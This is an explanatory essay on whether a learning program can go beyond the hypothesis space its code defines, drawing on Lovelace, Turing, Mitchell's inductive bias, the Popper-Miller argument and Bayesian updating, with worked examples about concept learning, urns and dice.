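# Can a learning program go beyond the representations its code defines?

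## The argument and the terms it uses

A learning program is a computer program whose behaviour depends on the data it has met so far. A spam filter that adjusts to its owner's mail is one, and so is a checkers program that improves with play. Whoever writes such a program decides what form its knowledge can take: a list of words with scores, a set of rules, a few billion numbers. An old argument concludes from this that learning programs never arrive at anything new. The programmer supplies the possibilities, and the data only settles which of them wins. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have all put the argument in their own words, usually without separating its steps. Written out, it runs like this:

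1. A program's code and its input together fix every step it takes.
2. Its output is therefore a deduction from the code and the input.
3. The code fixes in advance which representations the program can form.
4. Learning, including learning in nested probability models, only changes how much weight each of these representations carries.
5. So no program reaches a representation outside them.

The opening premise also holds for programs that use random numbers, provided the random numbers count as part of the input. A nested probability model assigns probabilities to its own probabilities. For example, a program that learns the meanings of words might also learn, one level up, whether words in this language tend to concern colour or size, and one level above that, how much languages differ in this respect. Each added level lets the program learn something that a model with fewer levels would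 have to assume. According to the argument, the program still can't go beyond the representations its code defines, because somebody had to write down the options at every level.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Many people find premise 3 obvious because of the first two premises, which are about fixed steps and deduction. Someone who showed that computation is more than deduction would still have to address the claim about reweighting.

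### The terms, in one small example

Experiments on concept learning often ask people to work out what a made-up word means. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe a typical case: a learner sees objects of various shapes, sizes and colours, hears which ones count as a "dax", and has to find the rule, which might be "small or red". Suppose someone writes a program for a simpler version of this game. The code records whether each object is SMALL and whether it is RED, and it can join these two facts with AND and OR.

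A *representation* is a state or expression inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses in its processing. For example, the expression SMALL OR RED is a representation if the program uses it to sort objects. SMALL and RED are *primitives*, elements that the language does not define from its other elements. The *compositional closure* of the primitives is everything that the rules of combination can build from them.

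The *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses a learner could ever output, given its code. For the dax program, it has four members: SMALL, RED, SMALL AND RED, and SMALL OR RED. Longer expressions exist, but each picks out the same objects as one of these four. As Rule and Piantadosi note, many programs draw samples from the space and never represent all of it at once.

A *prior probability* is the weight a hypothesis has before the data comes in, and a *posterior probability* is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

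$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data $d$ if $h$ is true. In the dax game, $P(d \mid h)$ is 1 if the hypothesis labels the object correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program first learns that a small blue object is a dax, and then that a large red one is too.

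| Hypothesis | Prior | After the small blue dax | After the large red dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| RED | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SMALL AND RED | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| SMALL OR RED | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. At the start, the support is all four hypotheses, and after two objects it is only SMALL OR RED. The third object is small and red but is not a dax, because the true rule is "small or red, but not both". Every hypothesis the program has is now wrong, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The true rule had zero prior probability, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor to get the posterior, so no data could have raised the rule's probability above zero.

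That is premise 4 in miniature: updating can knock hypotheses out of the support but cannot bring any in. Rule and Piantadosi extend the point to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers or weights. Training changes the weights, but the range of values they could take has to be there from the start. (They are setting out an opponent's reasoning at this point. Their own view is that people do learn new concepts.)

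Which concepts a learning program can represent depends heavily on the language its code supplies. If the dax program is also given the word NOT, its four concepts become sixteen, one for every way of sorting the four kinds of object into daxes and non-daxes. These include the missing rule, written as (SMALL OR RED) AND NOT (SMALL AND RED). The extreme case is a *universal language*, a programming language that can express every computable procedure. Python is an example, if the computer has unlimited memory. When a learner's hypotheses are Python programs, its code still fixes its hypothesis space, but that space includes every computable rule instead of only four.

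The last two terms name kinds of inference. *Deduction* is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. For example, all daxes are small and this is a dax, so this is small. *Induction* is inference whose conclusion says more than its premises guarantee. An example is that every dax so far has been small, so all daxes are small. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that no valid argument can show that cases we have not met resemble the ones we have. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, agreed. In *Science as Falsification*, he concludes that scientific theories are inventions that people try out and drop if observations contradict them. A common reply is that inductive conclusions are at least probable, but Popper rejects that too in *The Problem of Induction*. One can use the word "induction" without taking a side, because the definition requires only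 that the conclusion say more than the premises guarantee.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument is older than any working computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that was to take its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished building it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a memoir about the machine and added long notes. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of what it could do. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

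People tend to quote the remark by itself, but the rest of the notes make it narrower than it sounds. Lovelace pointed out that the engine could work through a formula that nobody had worked through before. She imagined inventing laws for series at random and having the engine compute numbers from them that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this hardly more than a philosophical amusement. She accepted that the output could be unforeseen, but denied that the engine could anticipate "any analytical relations or truths", and held that people had to supply the mathematics it followed.

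The best-known answer came a century later from Turing (1950), who gave several arguments of uneven strength. One concerns what Lovelace could have known. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then Babbage's could have done so with the right program, and Lovelace could not have known this from the evidence she had. This argument is fair to her, but it leaves open whether any computer does originate anything.

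Turing then recast the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been too hasty in working out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, the assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 fits that description, but hardly anyone sees this at a glance. He also had a small program on the computer at Manchester that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next.

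Both cases satisfy the premise about deduction, and they show that an output can follow from the code and still surprise the person who wrote it. This counts against Lovelace's remark as people usually read it, but not against the premises about representations. The code allowed only for sixteen-figure numbers, even if nobody predicted which one it would produce. Turing expected a different objection, that the surprise is a creative act of the observer and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

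Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then teaching it. He asked how learning could change the machine's rules if those rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He agreed that those rules never change. The rules that learning alters are, he wrote, of a "less pretentious kind", valid only for a time, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He added that the teacher of such a machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, which he found hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what we know how to order.

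Turing accepted that the code and input fix every step, but denied that the programmer must therefore know what the program will come to contain. He did not settle whether the changeable rules can ever take a form that the fixed rules did not provide for. He came closest to addressing this with an analogy to an atomic pile, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above that size. He thought most minds are like the small pile, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, but gave no argument that it could, and described these passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

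### Later forms

The disagreement returned in 1960, by which time learning programs existed. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned at the start of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that baffles their programmers. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, disagreed in the journal *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He added that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Both men could be right, because Wiener was writing about what programmers can foresee and Samuel about where the content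 comes from.

Since then the argument has appeared in at least three fields. The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied it to human minds, arguing from 1975 that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express. Some statisticians, including Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, make the related point that Bayesian updating within a model cannot supply a model that somebody left out. Followers of Popper apply the argument to AI. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Go-playing program AlphaGo creates no knowledge because its programmers supplied the knowledge.

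### Four meanings of "beyond"

Whether a program can go beyond the representations its code defines depends on what "beyond" means. People use the word in at least four senses. The argument could be sound for one sense and fail for another, so each needs to be assessed separately. The dax program can illustrate them all.

An output is *beyond the data* if the observations do not entail it. After one small blue dax and one large red dax, the program outputs SMALL OR RED. That rule covers small red objects, and the program has not yet seen one. (In the example above, the rule was wrong about them, which is the usual risk of induction.)

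A representation is *beyond the programmer's foresight* if nobody wrote it into the code or expected it. Suppose a programmer adds the word NOT so that the program can express "not red", and the program later returns "small or red, but not both". The programmer wrote the parts of this representation but did not expect them to be combined this way.

Something is *beyond practical reach* if the system could express it but could not find it with the time and memory it has. If the program records twenty yes-or-no facts about each object instead of two, it can use AND, OR and NOT to express $2^{2^{20}}$ different concepts, a number with 315,653 digits. No computer could test them all one at a time, so a program that searched that way would miss nearly all of them. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, another LessWrong essay, discusses an idealised learner that considers every program able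 to reproduce its data. The essay treats a shortage of time as ruling out the long programs, and the true program may be one of those. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish a hypothesis that a learner has no time to find from one that its code rules out.

Finally, something is *beyond expressibility* if no state the code allows could express it. Suppose the daxes are the heavy objects. The program has no record of weight, and no combination of SMALL and RED means "heavy", however long the program runs. If the heavy objects in this game happen to be exactly the red ones, the program can settle on RED and sort every object correctly, but it still doesn't represent weight. Taken literally, step 5 of the argument concerns only this meaning. Lovelace's "originate" and Samuel's "put in" are much looser, and much of the argument's appeal comes from treating a point about expressibility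 as if it were about foresight or data.

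## Whether running a program is only deduction

Ordinary computers satisfy the first premise of the argument, since the code and input determine every step they take. This seems to lead to the second premise. If a person with the code and input could deduce on paper what the program will print, then the program must be deducing too. Whether that follows depends on what the person has proved.

### An urn and three programs

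Suppose an urn holds red and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball ten times, putting it back and shaking the urn each time, and eight of the draws are red. The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave in the eighteenth century, is a formula for the probability that the next draw is red. After $s$ red draws in $n$, that probability is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which here is 9/12, or 0.75.

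The rule comes from Bayes' rule and an assumption about the prior, namely that before the first draw every share $\theta$ of red balls between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A particular run of eight red and two white draws has probability $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$. Averaging $\theta$ over the posterior gives

$$P(\text{red next}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{9}(1-\theta)^{2}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{8}(1-\theta)^{2}\,d\theta} = \frac{9!\,2!/12!}{8!\,2!/11!} = \frac{9}{12}$$

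A program that applies the rule to these draws will print 0.75, and there is no room for doubt about that. But there are two claims here, and they are easy to confuse:

- Program P, run on data D, prints H.
- D entails H, meaning that H has to be true if D is.

The first claim is provable for any program that finishes its run, because the step-by-step record of the run is a proof. The second is usually false. For example, H might be the claim that about three-quarters of the balls are red. Drawing eight reds in ten doesn't rule out an urn with only one red ball in a hundred, although such an urn would produce that result only about once in 230 trillion attempts.

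Suppose two more programs process the same draws. One prints the share of red draws so far, which is 0.8. The other always prints 0.5, because its programmer was sure that the urn was half red and half white. All three outputs are provable from the code and the draws, but at most one of them is the correct share of red balls in the urn. The draws do not entail an answer, since all three programs run exactly as written and give different answers that are consistent with the data.

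The confusion comes from treating the code as a premise. An instruction such as "add one to the number of reds" is neither true nor false, so nothing follows from it until somebody turns it into a statement. "This program contains that instruction" is true, and it entails facts about what will appear on the screen. "What this program prints about urns is correct" would let us deduce H, but it may well be false. Being able to deduce what a program will print doesn't make running it a deduction. An engineer can also deduce what a washing machine will do from its wiring and the position of the dial, but the machine isn't deducing anything when it washes clothes.

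In *Machine Guessing*, the philosopher David Miller holds that revising probabilities in light of evidence "consists entirely of deductive moves within the theory of probability", and he thinks it tendentious to call the result inductive inference. He also endorses John Stuart Mill's point that the conclusion of a deduction only repeats, in whole or in part, what the premises state. He is right that the moves are deductive, since getting from the prior and the draws to 0.75 is algebra. But the algebra proves only that 0.75 is the answer for anyone who starts from that prior. Someone who bets on this urn at those odds has also adopted the prior, which the draws did not supply.

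The same gap appears in a puzzle from a blog post, *Classical vs Bayesian Reasoning* (2021), even though the player knows all the rules. Three of the sixteen squares in a grid hide pits, and any square beside a pit has a breeze. The player has safely visited a corner square and its two neighbours, felt a breeze in both neighbours, and can continue only through one of three squares. The player can't deduce that any of these is safe. Exactly 76 arrangements of the pits fit what the player knows. The middle square of the three has a pit in 66 of them, and each of the other two has one in 21. The player can deduce these counts, but the advice to avoid the middle square also depends on the 76 arrangements being equally likely, which no rule of the game guarantees.

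### Adding the missing assumptions

A defender of the argument has a decent reply. The extra assumptions are in the program because the programmer built them in, and once they join the premises, the output does follow. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned this thought into a definition. In 1980 he used the word *bias* for any basis on which a learner chooses between generalisations, other than their fit with the cases it has seen. His 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* makes this exact. Let $L(x, D)$ be the answer that learner $L$ gives about a new case $x$ after seeing data $D$. The *inductive bias* of $L$ is any minimal set of assumptions $B$ such that, for every new case and every set of training data,

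$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash L(x, D)$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the right side is provable from the left. "Minimal" means that $B$ contains nothing the proofs could do without.

Suppose the dax program, with its four hypotheses, answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. It learns that a small blue object is a dax, which leaves SMALL and SMALL OR RED. It will call a small red object a dax, since both rules cover it, and will give no answer about a large red one. The data alone does not entail the answer about the small red object, but the data and the assumption that the true rule is one of the four together do. In the original example that assumption was false, and the small red object was not a dax. The program's answer was wrong because $B$ was wrong, even though the proof was valid and the observation was accurate.

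Mitchell compared learners by how much they assume. A program that stores the cases it has seen and looks them up needs no $B$. Its answers follow from the data, but it cannot classify a case it has not seen. Of the learners he compared, the one that assumes the most always picks the narrowest rule that fits. After one small blue dax, it would pick SMALL and classify the large red object as not a dax, which is also wrong here. That answer follows deductively only if we assume both that the rule is one of the four and that things are not daxes unless there is reason to think so.

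This supports much of the argument. Every deterministic learner has some $B$, because the assumption that all its answers are correct is always available. We can therefore redescribe any such learner as a theorem prover that has $B$ among its axioms and gives the same answers. But the two match only in their inputs and outputs. The dax program contains no statement that the true rule is one of four, and it never reasons from one. Mitchell himself remarked that, in a sense, the bias exists only in the eye of the beholder.

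One can build a program that does contain the sentence. The computer scientists Russell and Grosof showed that committing to a hypothesis space is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence, so a learner can store its bias as an explicit statement. *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Grosof and Russell, 1990) encodes bias so that contrary observations weaken it. It uses a non-monotonic logic, in which a new premise can overturn an old conclusion. A dax program built this way would hold "the rule is one of these four" as a default and drop it on meeting the small red object. Grosof and Russell call these inductive leaps deductions, but they are not deductions in the ordinary sense, since the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false.

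None of this explains where $B$ comes from, and the data can't supply it. Before the small red object turned up, the dax program's data was as consistent with its assumption being false as with it being true. An observation can refute a $B$ of this kind, as that object did, but a run of consistent observations doesn't prove it.

Perhaps $B$ follows from something more general. Stuart Russell's *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986) explores this idea with the example of a traveller who meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian, and concludes that all Italians speak it. She then learns that his name is Giuseppe but does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Each generalisation has one case in its favour, but she draws only the first because she already believes that people in one country tend to share a language and that social groups use a variety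 of names. If people in one country always shared a language, hearing one Italian would be enough to prove that all Italians speak Italian.

Russell looked for the general form of such background rules. One form fits the belief that cars in Japan either all drive on the left or all drive on the right:

$$\forall x, y\,[P(x) \wedge P(y) \wedge Q(y) \Rightarrow Q(x)]$$

Here $P$ stands for being a car in Japan and $Q$ for driving on the left. Seeing one car in Japan drive on the left is then enough to conclude that they all do. To find more rules like this, Russell wrote a program that worked backwards from a generalisation to sets of premises that would imply it. The simplest starting point had 20 possible predecessors and the average one at the next level had around 350, so he used his own judgement to steer the search towards plausible ones. The program found some kinds of rule he had not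 expected.

But somebody has to find out whether the rule about Japanese cars is true. Watching cars in Japan doesn't help, because each car that supports the rule is already direct evidence for the generalisation the rule was meant to support. According to Russell, people believe the rule because of a wider regularity about countries in general. That regularity needs its own support, perhaps from an even wider one, and he accepted that the chain has to end in plain generalisation from cases, which he thought no proof could justify. A nested probability model has the same problem, because its top level depends on what the programmer chose.

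The philosopher Bertrand Russell had made this point about the most general of these assumptions, the principle that regularities observed many times without exception will probably hold next time. Inferring this principle from past regularities would be circular, because the inference would need the principle. Miller quotes Russell's passage but draws a different lesson. He thinks the search for a justification was the mistake. Applying Popper's account of conjecture to machines, he thinks a learning machine either guesses or applies a procedure that somebody has guessed will suit the task.

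Nobody has deduced $B$, whether it is a guess or an assumption. The defender can have a valid proof of every answer a learner gives, but only by using $B$ as a premise, and $B$ goes beyond the data. This does not show that the learner could have had a different or better $B$ than its code allowed.

### Popper and Miller's proof

The discussion so far has assumed that evidence supports a hypothesis inductively when it makes the hypothesis more probable without proving it. Popper and Miller (1983) denied this in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, a two-page paper in *Nature*. They admitted that such proofs had been falling "dead-born from the Press" since Hume, and that Popper had been producing them for more than fifty years. If their proof works, a program that updates probabilities does no induction, and the second premise has a much stronger defence than the one about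 fixed steps.

The proof measures how far evidence $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$ by the change in the hypothesis's probability:

$$s(h \mid e) = p(h \mid e) - p(h)$$

It then splits $h$ into two statements, ($h$ or $e$) and ($h$ or not-$e$), which together are equivalent to $h$. If $e$ is true, the second statement implies $h$, and if $e$ is false, the first one does.

At least one of the two statements is always true, and both are true exactly when $h$ is. Their probabilities therefore add up to $1 + p(h)$ before the evidence and to $1 + p(h \mid e)$ after it. Subtracting one sum from the other shows that the supports add up too:

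$$s(h \mid e) = s(h \lor e \mid e) + s(h \lor \neg e \mid e)$$

The evidence entails ($h$ or $e$), so the probability of that statement rises to 1, and its support is $1 - p(h \lor e)$, which is never negative. The other statement, ($h$ or not-$e$), fails only if $e$ is true and $h$ is false. Its probability beforehand is therefore $1 - p(e)(1 - p(h \mid e))$, and once $e$ is known it is simply $p(h \mid e)$. The difference is

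$$s(h \lor \neg e \mid e) = -(1 - p(h \mid e))(1 - p(e))$$

Neither factor can be below zero, so this support is never positive. Roll a die, let $h$ be "six", and let $e$ be "even":

| Statement | True if the die shows | Before | Given "even" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| six or even | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| six or not even | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

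The gain of 1/6 is 1/2 minus 1/3. Popper and Miller regard the gain of 1/2 as deductive, because "even" entails "six or even". The remaining part, "six or not even", is what must be added to "even" to get "six", so they call it everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. The evidence lowers the probability of that part, and the formula shows that this happens for every hypothesis and all evidence, except in limiting cases where the support is zero. They concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive.

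The algebra is correct, but it is a mistake to call ($h$ or not-$e$) the part that goes beyond the evidence. That statement is true whenever $e$ is false, whatever $h$ says. In the die example, it is automatically true for 1, 3 and 5, and learning that the die shows an even number rules out exactly those three cases. Any statement constructed this way will lose probability, so the loss is no sign that the evidence fails to support anything beyond itself. Cussens, in *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support*, shows how odd the underlying test is. For Popper and Miller, evidence supports a hypothesis purely inductively only if the two have no consequences in common, which requires the hypothesis to follow from the evidence being false. Hardly any of what people call induction meets that condition.

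Richard Jeffrey, Michael Redhead and others objected early on that the split does not isolate what goes beyond the evidence. As Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains, most of what follows from $h$ follows only from the two parts together. In the die example, "six" entails 31 different statements about the result, counting itself but not the trivial statement that covers all six faces. Seven of them follow from "six or even", three follow from "six or not even", and the other 21 follow from neither alone. None of those 21 follows from "even", so they all go beyond the evidence in the plain sense, yet "even" makes nine of them more probable. For example, the probability of "more than three" rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

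Popper and Miller replied in 1987 that the critics had their facts right but that the objection failed, because it had not shown that evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability when the two have no deductive connection. It is true that the objection had not shown this. "Even" and "more than three" both entail "neither one nor three", and without some overlap of this kind the positive term in the equation would be zero. But the critics were attacking the claim that ($h$ or not-$e$) contains everything that goes beyond $e$, and the reply does not defend that claim. Intellectual Mathematics treats the reply as a diversion. Miller later added that finding a better account of the extra content was a problem for people who believe in induction. Mura attempted this in *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive* (1989), with a new definition of "going beyond" on which typical predictions from repeated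 cases count as purely inductive.

The other part of the split, ($h$ or $e$), also has problems. Donald Gillies defended the proof by arguing that since $e$ entails ($h$ or $e$), $e$'s support for it must be purely deductive. Suppose the hypothesis is "five" and the die shows an even number. The probability of "five or even" rises from 2/3 to 1, so by Gillies's reasoning "five" receives deductive support of 1/3 from evidence that refutes it. Intellectual Mathematics credits the general form of this objection to Townsend, and notes that Popper and Miller were more careful than Gillies and never outright equated support for ($h$ or $e$) with deductive support.

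Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, pressed a similar point without any refuted hypotheses. He constructed two cases in which the logical relations between hypothesis and evidence are identical and only the probabilities differ:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Support for ($h$ or $e$) | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Support for ($h$ or not-$e$) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
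| Support for $h$ | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The evidence favours the hypothesis in the first case and counts against it in the second. That difference comes entirely from ($h$ or $e$), the supposedly deductive part, although nothing deductive has changed. Eells attributes this to the fact that entailment has no degrees. It fixes the final probability of ($h$ or $e$) at 1 but doesn't fix the starting probability, and support measures the increase from one to the other. So a statement can follow deductively from the evidence and still get support that isn't purely deductive.

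Some replies to the proof fail. Dunn and Hellman used a mirror-image split to reach the opposite conclusion, but *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction* rejects their version because its pieces are not parts of the hypothesis. The same article ends by strengthening Redhead's criticism of the proof. In 1994 Howson and Franklin wrote that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence, and Intellectual Mathematics quotes them with approval. The rejection looks right. A program that updates its probabilities on the roll of a die will print 1/3 for "six" whichever side is right, and the proof gives no good reason to say that the evidence had already settled the matter.

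### Generalising by a fixed procedure

Computer science has its own reason for distinguishing fixed steps from deduction. A section of Wu's (2025) Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, is titled "Determinism does not imply deduction". Wu considers a circuit of logic gates that takes a string of $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. The task is to estimate the circuit's average output over all $2^n$ inputs after running it on only 100 of them.

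An inductive estimator returns the average of the 100 results. What Wu calls a deductive estimator treats the other inputs as unknown, each as likely to give 1 as 0, until somebody points out a feature of the circuit that connects them to the ones already tested. If $y_i$ is the result on the $i$-th input, its estimate is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(2^n - 100) + \sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i}{2^n}$$

Suppose the circuit takes 20 bits and returns 1 on all 100 tests. The inductive estimate is 1, but the deductive estimate is about 0.50005, because the tests cover only 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

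The first estimate uses 100 inputs chosen at random, but Wu argues that an estimate can be inductive without randomness. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short string of bits into a long one that no efficient test can tell from a random string. Many computer scientists believe that good ones exist. With one of these, an estimator can be fully deterministic, choosing its sample by a fixed procedure and giving the same answer every time, and still generalise from the inputs it has tried to those it has not. Both estimators satisfy the premise about fixed steps, so we can't use that premise to determine whether a program is generalising.

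Wu uses "deductive" more loosely than logicians do. He means reasoning from the structure of a thing instead of from a sample of its behaviour, and this reasoning can go badly wrong. For example, he estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 constraints on rows, columns and boxes as if they were independent. This gives about 0.00003 grids, when the real number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. Neither of his estimates for the circuit is strictly a deduction. The 100 tests show only that at least 100 inputs give 1, so the average lies between about 0.0001 and 1.

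In the circuit example, unlike the urn, the computer has a complete description, which entails the exact average. A program could find that average by trying every input, which would be easy with 20 bits but infeasible with 300, when there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Unless the circuit's structure allows a shortcut, the program then has to generalise, even though its data already determines the answer.

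Mathematicians also argue from checked cases. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. Those checks persuade many people that the conjecture is true, but they don't prove that it holds for the next even number. Wu counts this argument as inductive, even though each check is a calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as a separate process slowly proves theorems. Standard probability theory doesn't help much here, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, even if nobody has proved it yet. Turing had objected to much the same assumption, that a mind presented with a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

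The program's probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and its price is the program's current probability for the claim. The paper's standard is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. To meet this standard, the program works through a list of possible trading strategies that grows every day. It combines the strategies listed so far into one large trader, limiting how much each may lose, and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing however the open questions turn out.

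Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this requirement alone that the price of each claim settles toward a limit, and that these limits obey the laws of probability. They also prove that if a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs arrive much later. For digits of π too far along to calculate in the time available, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 1/10, provided no efficient strategy can find a pattern that beats those odds.

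The program contains no randomness, so the price it assigns to a given claim on a given day can be proved as a theorem about the program. A separate theorem shows that no efficient strategy can exploit its prices. Neither theorem settles whether a particular digit is a 7. The proofs also don't give a date by which any particular price must be accurate, and the program is far too slow for practical use.

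## What a probability model cannot learn, however deeply nested

A learner's assumptions are often a short list of hypotheses. According to premise 4 of the argument, learning only changes the weight of each hypothesis, however many levels the probability model has. An example small enough to work through by hand shows how much of the premise is right.

### Ten rules out of sixteen

Suppose each object is either red or not and either round or not, which makes four kinds of object. A rule accepts some of these kinds and rejects the others, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. A program considers only conjunctions, which are rules that join requirements with AND. It can require an object to be red, require it not to be red, or ignore colour, and it has the same three options for shape. That makes nine rules, one of which ignores both features and accepts everything. A contradictory requirement,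 such as "red and not red", adds a tenth rule that accepts nothing. The other six rules, such as "red or round", are not conjunctions.

Let "red or round" be the true rule, and suppose every label is correct. Three objects are enough to refute everything the program can express:

| Object | Label | Conjunctions that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| red, not round | accepted | red; not round; red and not round; everything |
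| round, not red | accepted | everything |
| neither red nor round | rejected | none |

Bayes' rule now gives zero divided by zero, as it did for the dax program, so the program has at least failed in a way anyone can see.

Most practical models allow for noise, which makes the failure harder to see. Suppose the code treats each label as having a 0.1 chance of being wrong. A rule that gets a label wrong has its probability multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.9, so no rule's probability drops to zero. The program is given 100 correctly labelled objects, of which 10 are round but not red and 30 are of each other kind. "Red" gets 90 of them right. The next best conjunctions, "round" and "everything", get 70. If the ten rules started out equally probable, the odds on "red" against either of these are $9^{20}$ to 1, or about 12 quintillion to one. The program therefore gives almost all its probability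 to a false rule, and more data of the same sort will increase that rule's share.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general result. After $n$ observations, under fairly mild conditions,

$$p(h \mid d_1, \ldots, d_n) \approx p(h)\, e^{-n\,(d(h) - d^*)}$$

Here $d(h)$ measures how far the predictions of hypothesis $h$ are from the true distribution of the data, per observation, and $d^*$ is the smallest such distance within the support. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the true distribution, which may still be far from it.

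Rules can also tie. If the four kinds of object are equally common, "red", "round" and "everything" are each wrong about one object in four. The most probable rule at any moment is the one that has met the fewest exceptions so far. A lead of five objects gives odds of 59,049 to one, but the leading rule keeps changing. Gelman and Shalizi note that the posterior can alternate between tied rules forever.

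### All sixteen rules

Letting the program consider every rule does not enable it to predict cases it has not seen. Suppose each of the sixteen rules has a prior of 1/16 and the labels are again always correct. After the three objects in the table, two rules remain, "red or round" and "red or round, but not both". They differ only on objects that are both red and round, the only combination the program has not seen. Each rule has probability 1/2, so the program gives each label probability 1/2 for such an object.

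Whichever three kinds the program has seen, and whatever their labels, exactly one of the sixteen rules fits the labels and accepts the fourth kind, and exactly one fits them and rejects it. Adding features doesn't help. With twenty features there are 1,048,576 kinds of object, and even after the program has seen a million of them, half the rules that fit the labels accept any kind it hasn't seen and half reject it. The program can store labels but can't generalise from them, much like the lookup program in Mitchell's comparison.

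*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from the premise that learning is impossible without constraints of some sort. A constraint can make some hypotheses less probable than others without excluding any. Suppose the program gives "red or round" a prior of 0.08 and "red or round, but not both" a prior of 0.02. After the three objects, it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a red, round object being accepted, and it can still switch to the second rule if the object is rejected. The unequal weights are a bias in Mitchell's sense, just as a short list of hypotheses is. So a program can generalise without ruling out any rule about colour and shape, though it still has no way to express "heavy".

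### Why zero stays zero

Evidence can raise a tiny prior but not a prior of zero. As the dax program showed, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor, and zero times any factor is zero. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, so the probability stays zero after any number of observations.

Any exact value of a continuous quantity usually has probability zero, so the result has to be stated for ranges. For example, someone who is sure that at most 70 per cent of the balls in an urn are red will give the range above 70 per cent a prior of zero. If the draws keep coming out 80 per cent red, the posterior will concentrate just below 70 per cent and stay at zero above it.

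In the noisy version of the red-or-round game, the rule "red or round" gets all 100 labels right, and the data are about 3.5 billion times as probable under it as under "red". If the program had given the true rule a prior of one in a million, it would have ended up favouring that rule by roughly 35,000 to one. With a prior of zero, the same evidence leaves the rule's probability at zero. Gelman and Shalizi write that for such a learner the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

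This problem remains despite a standard convergence theorem. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's posterior will concentrate on the truth with probability 1, but that probability is calculated from the learner's own prior. Gelman and Shalizi point out that if the truth is outside the prior's support, the learner still assigns probability 1 to converging on it and probability 0 to the data on which it won't.

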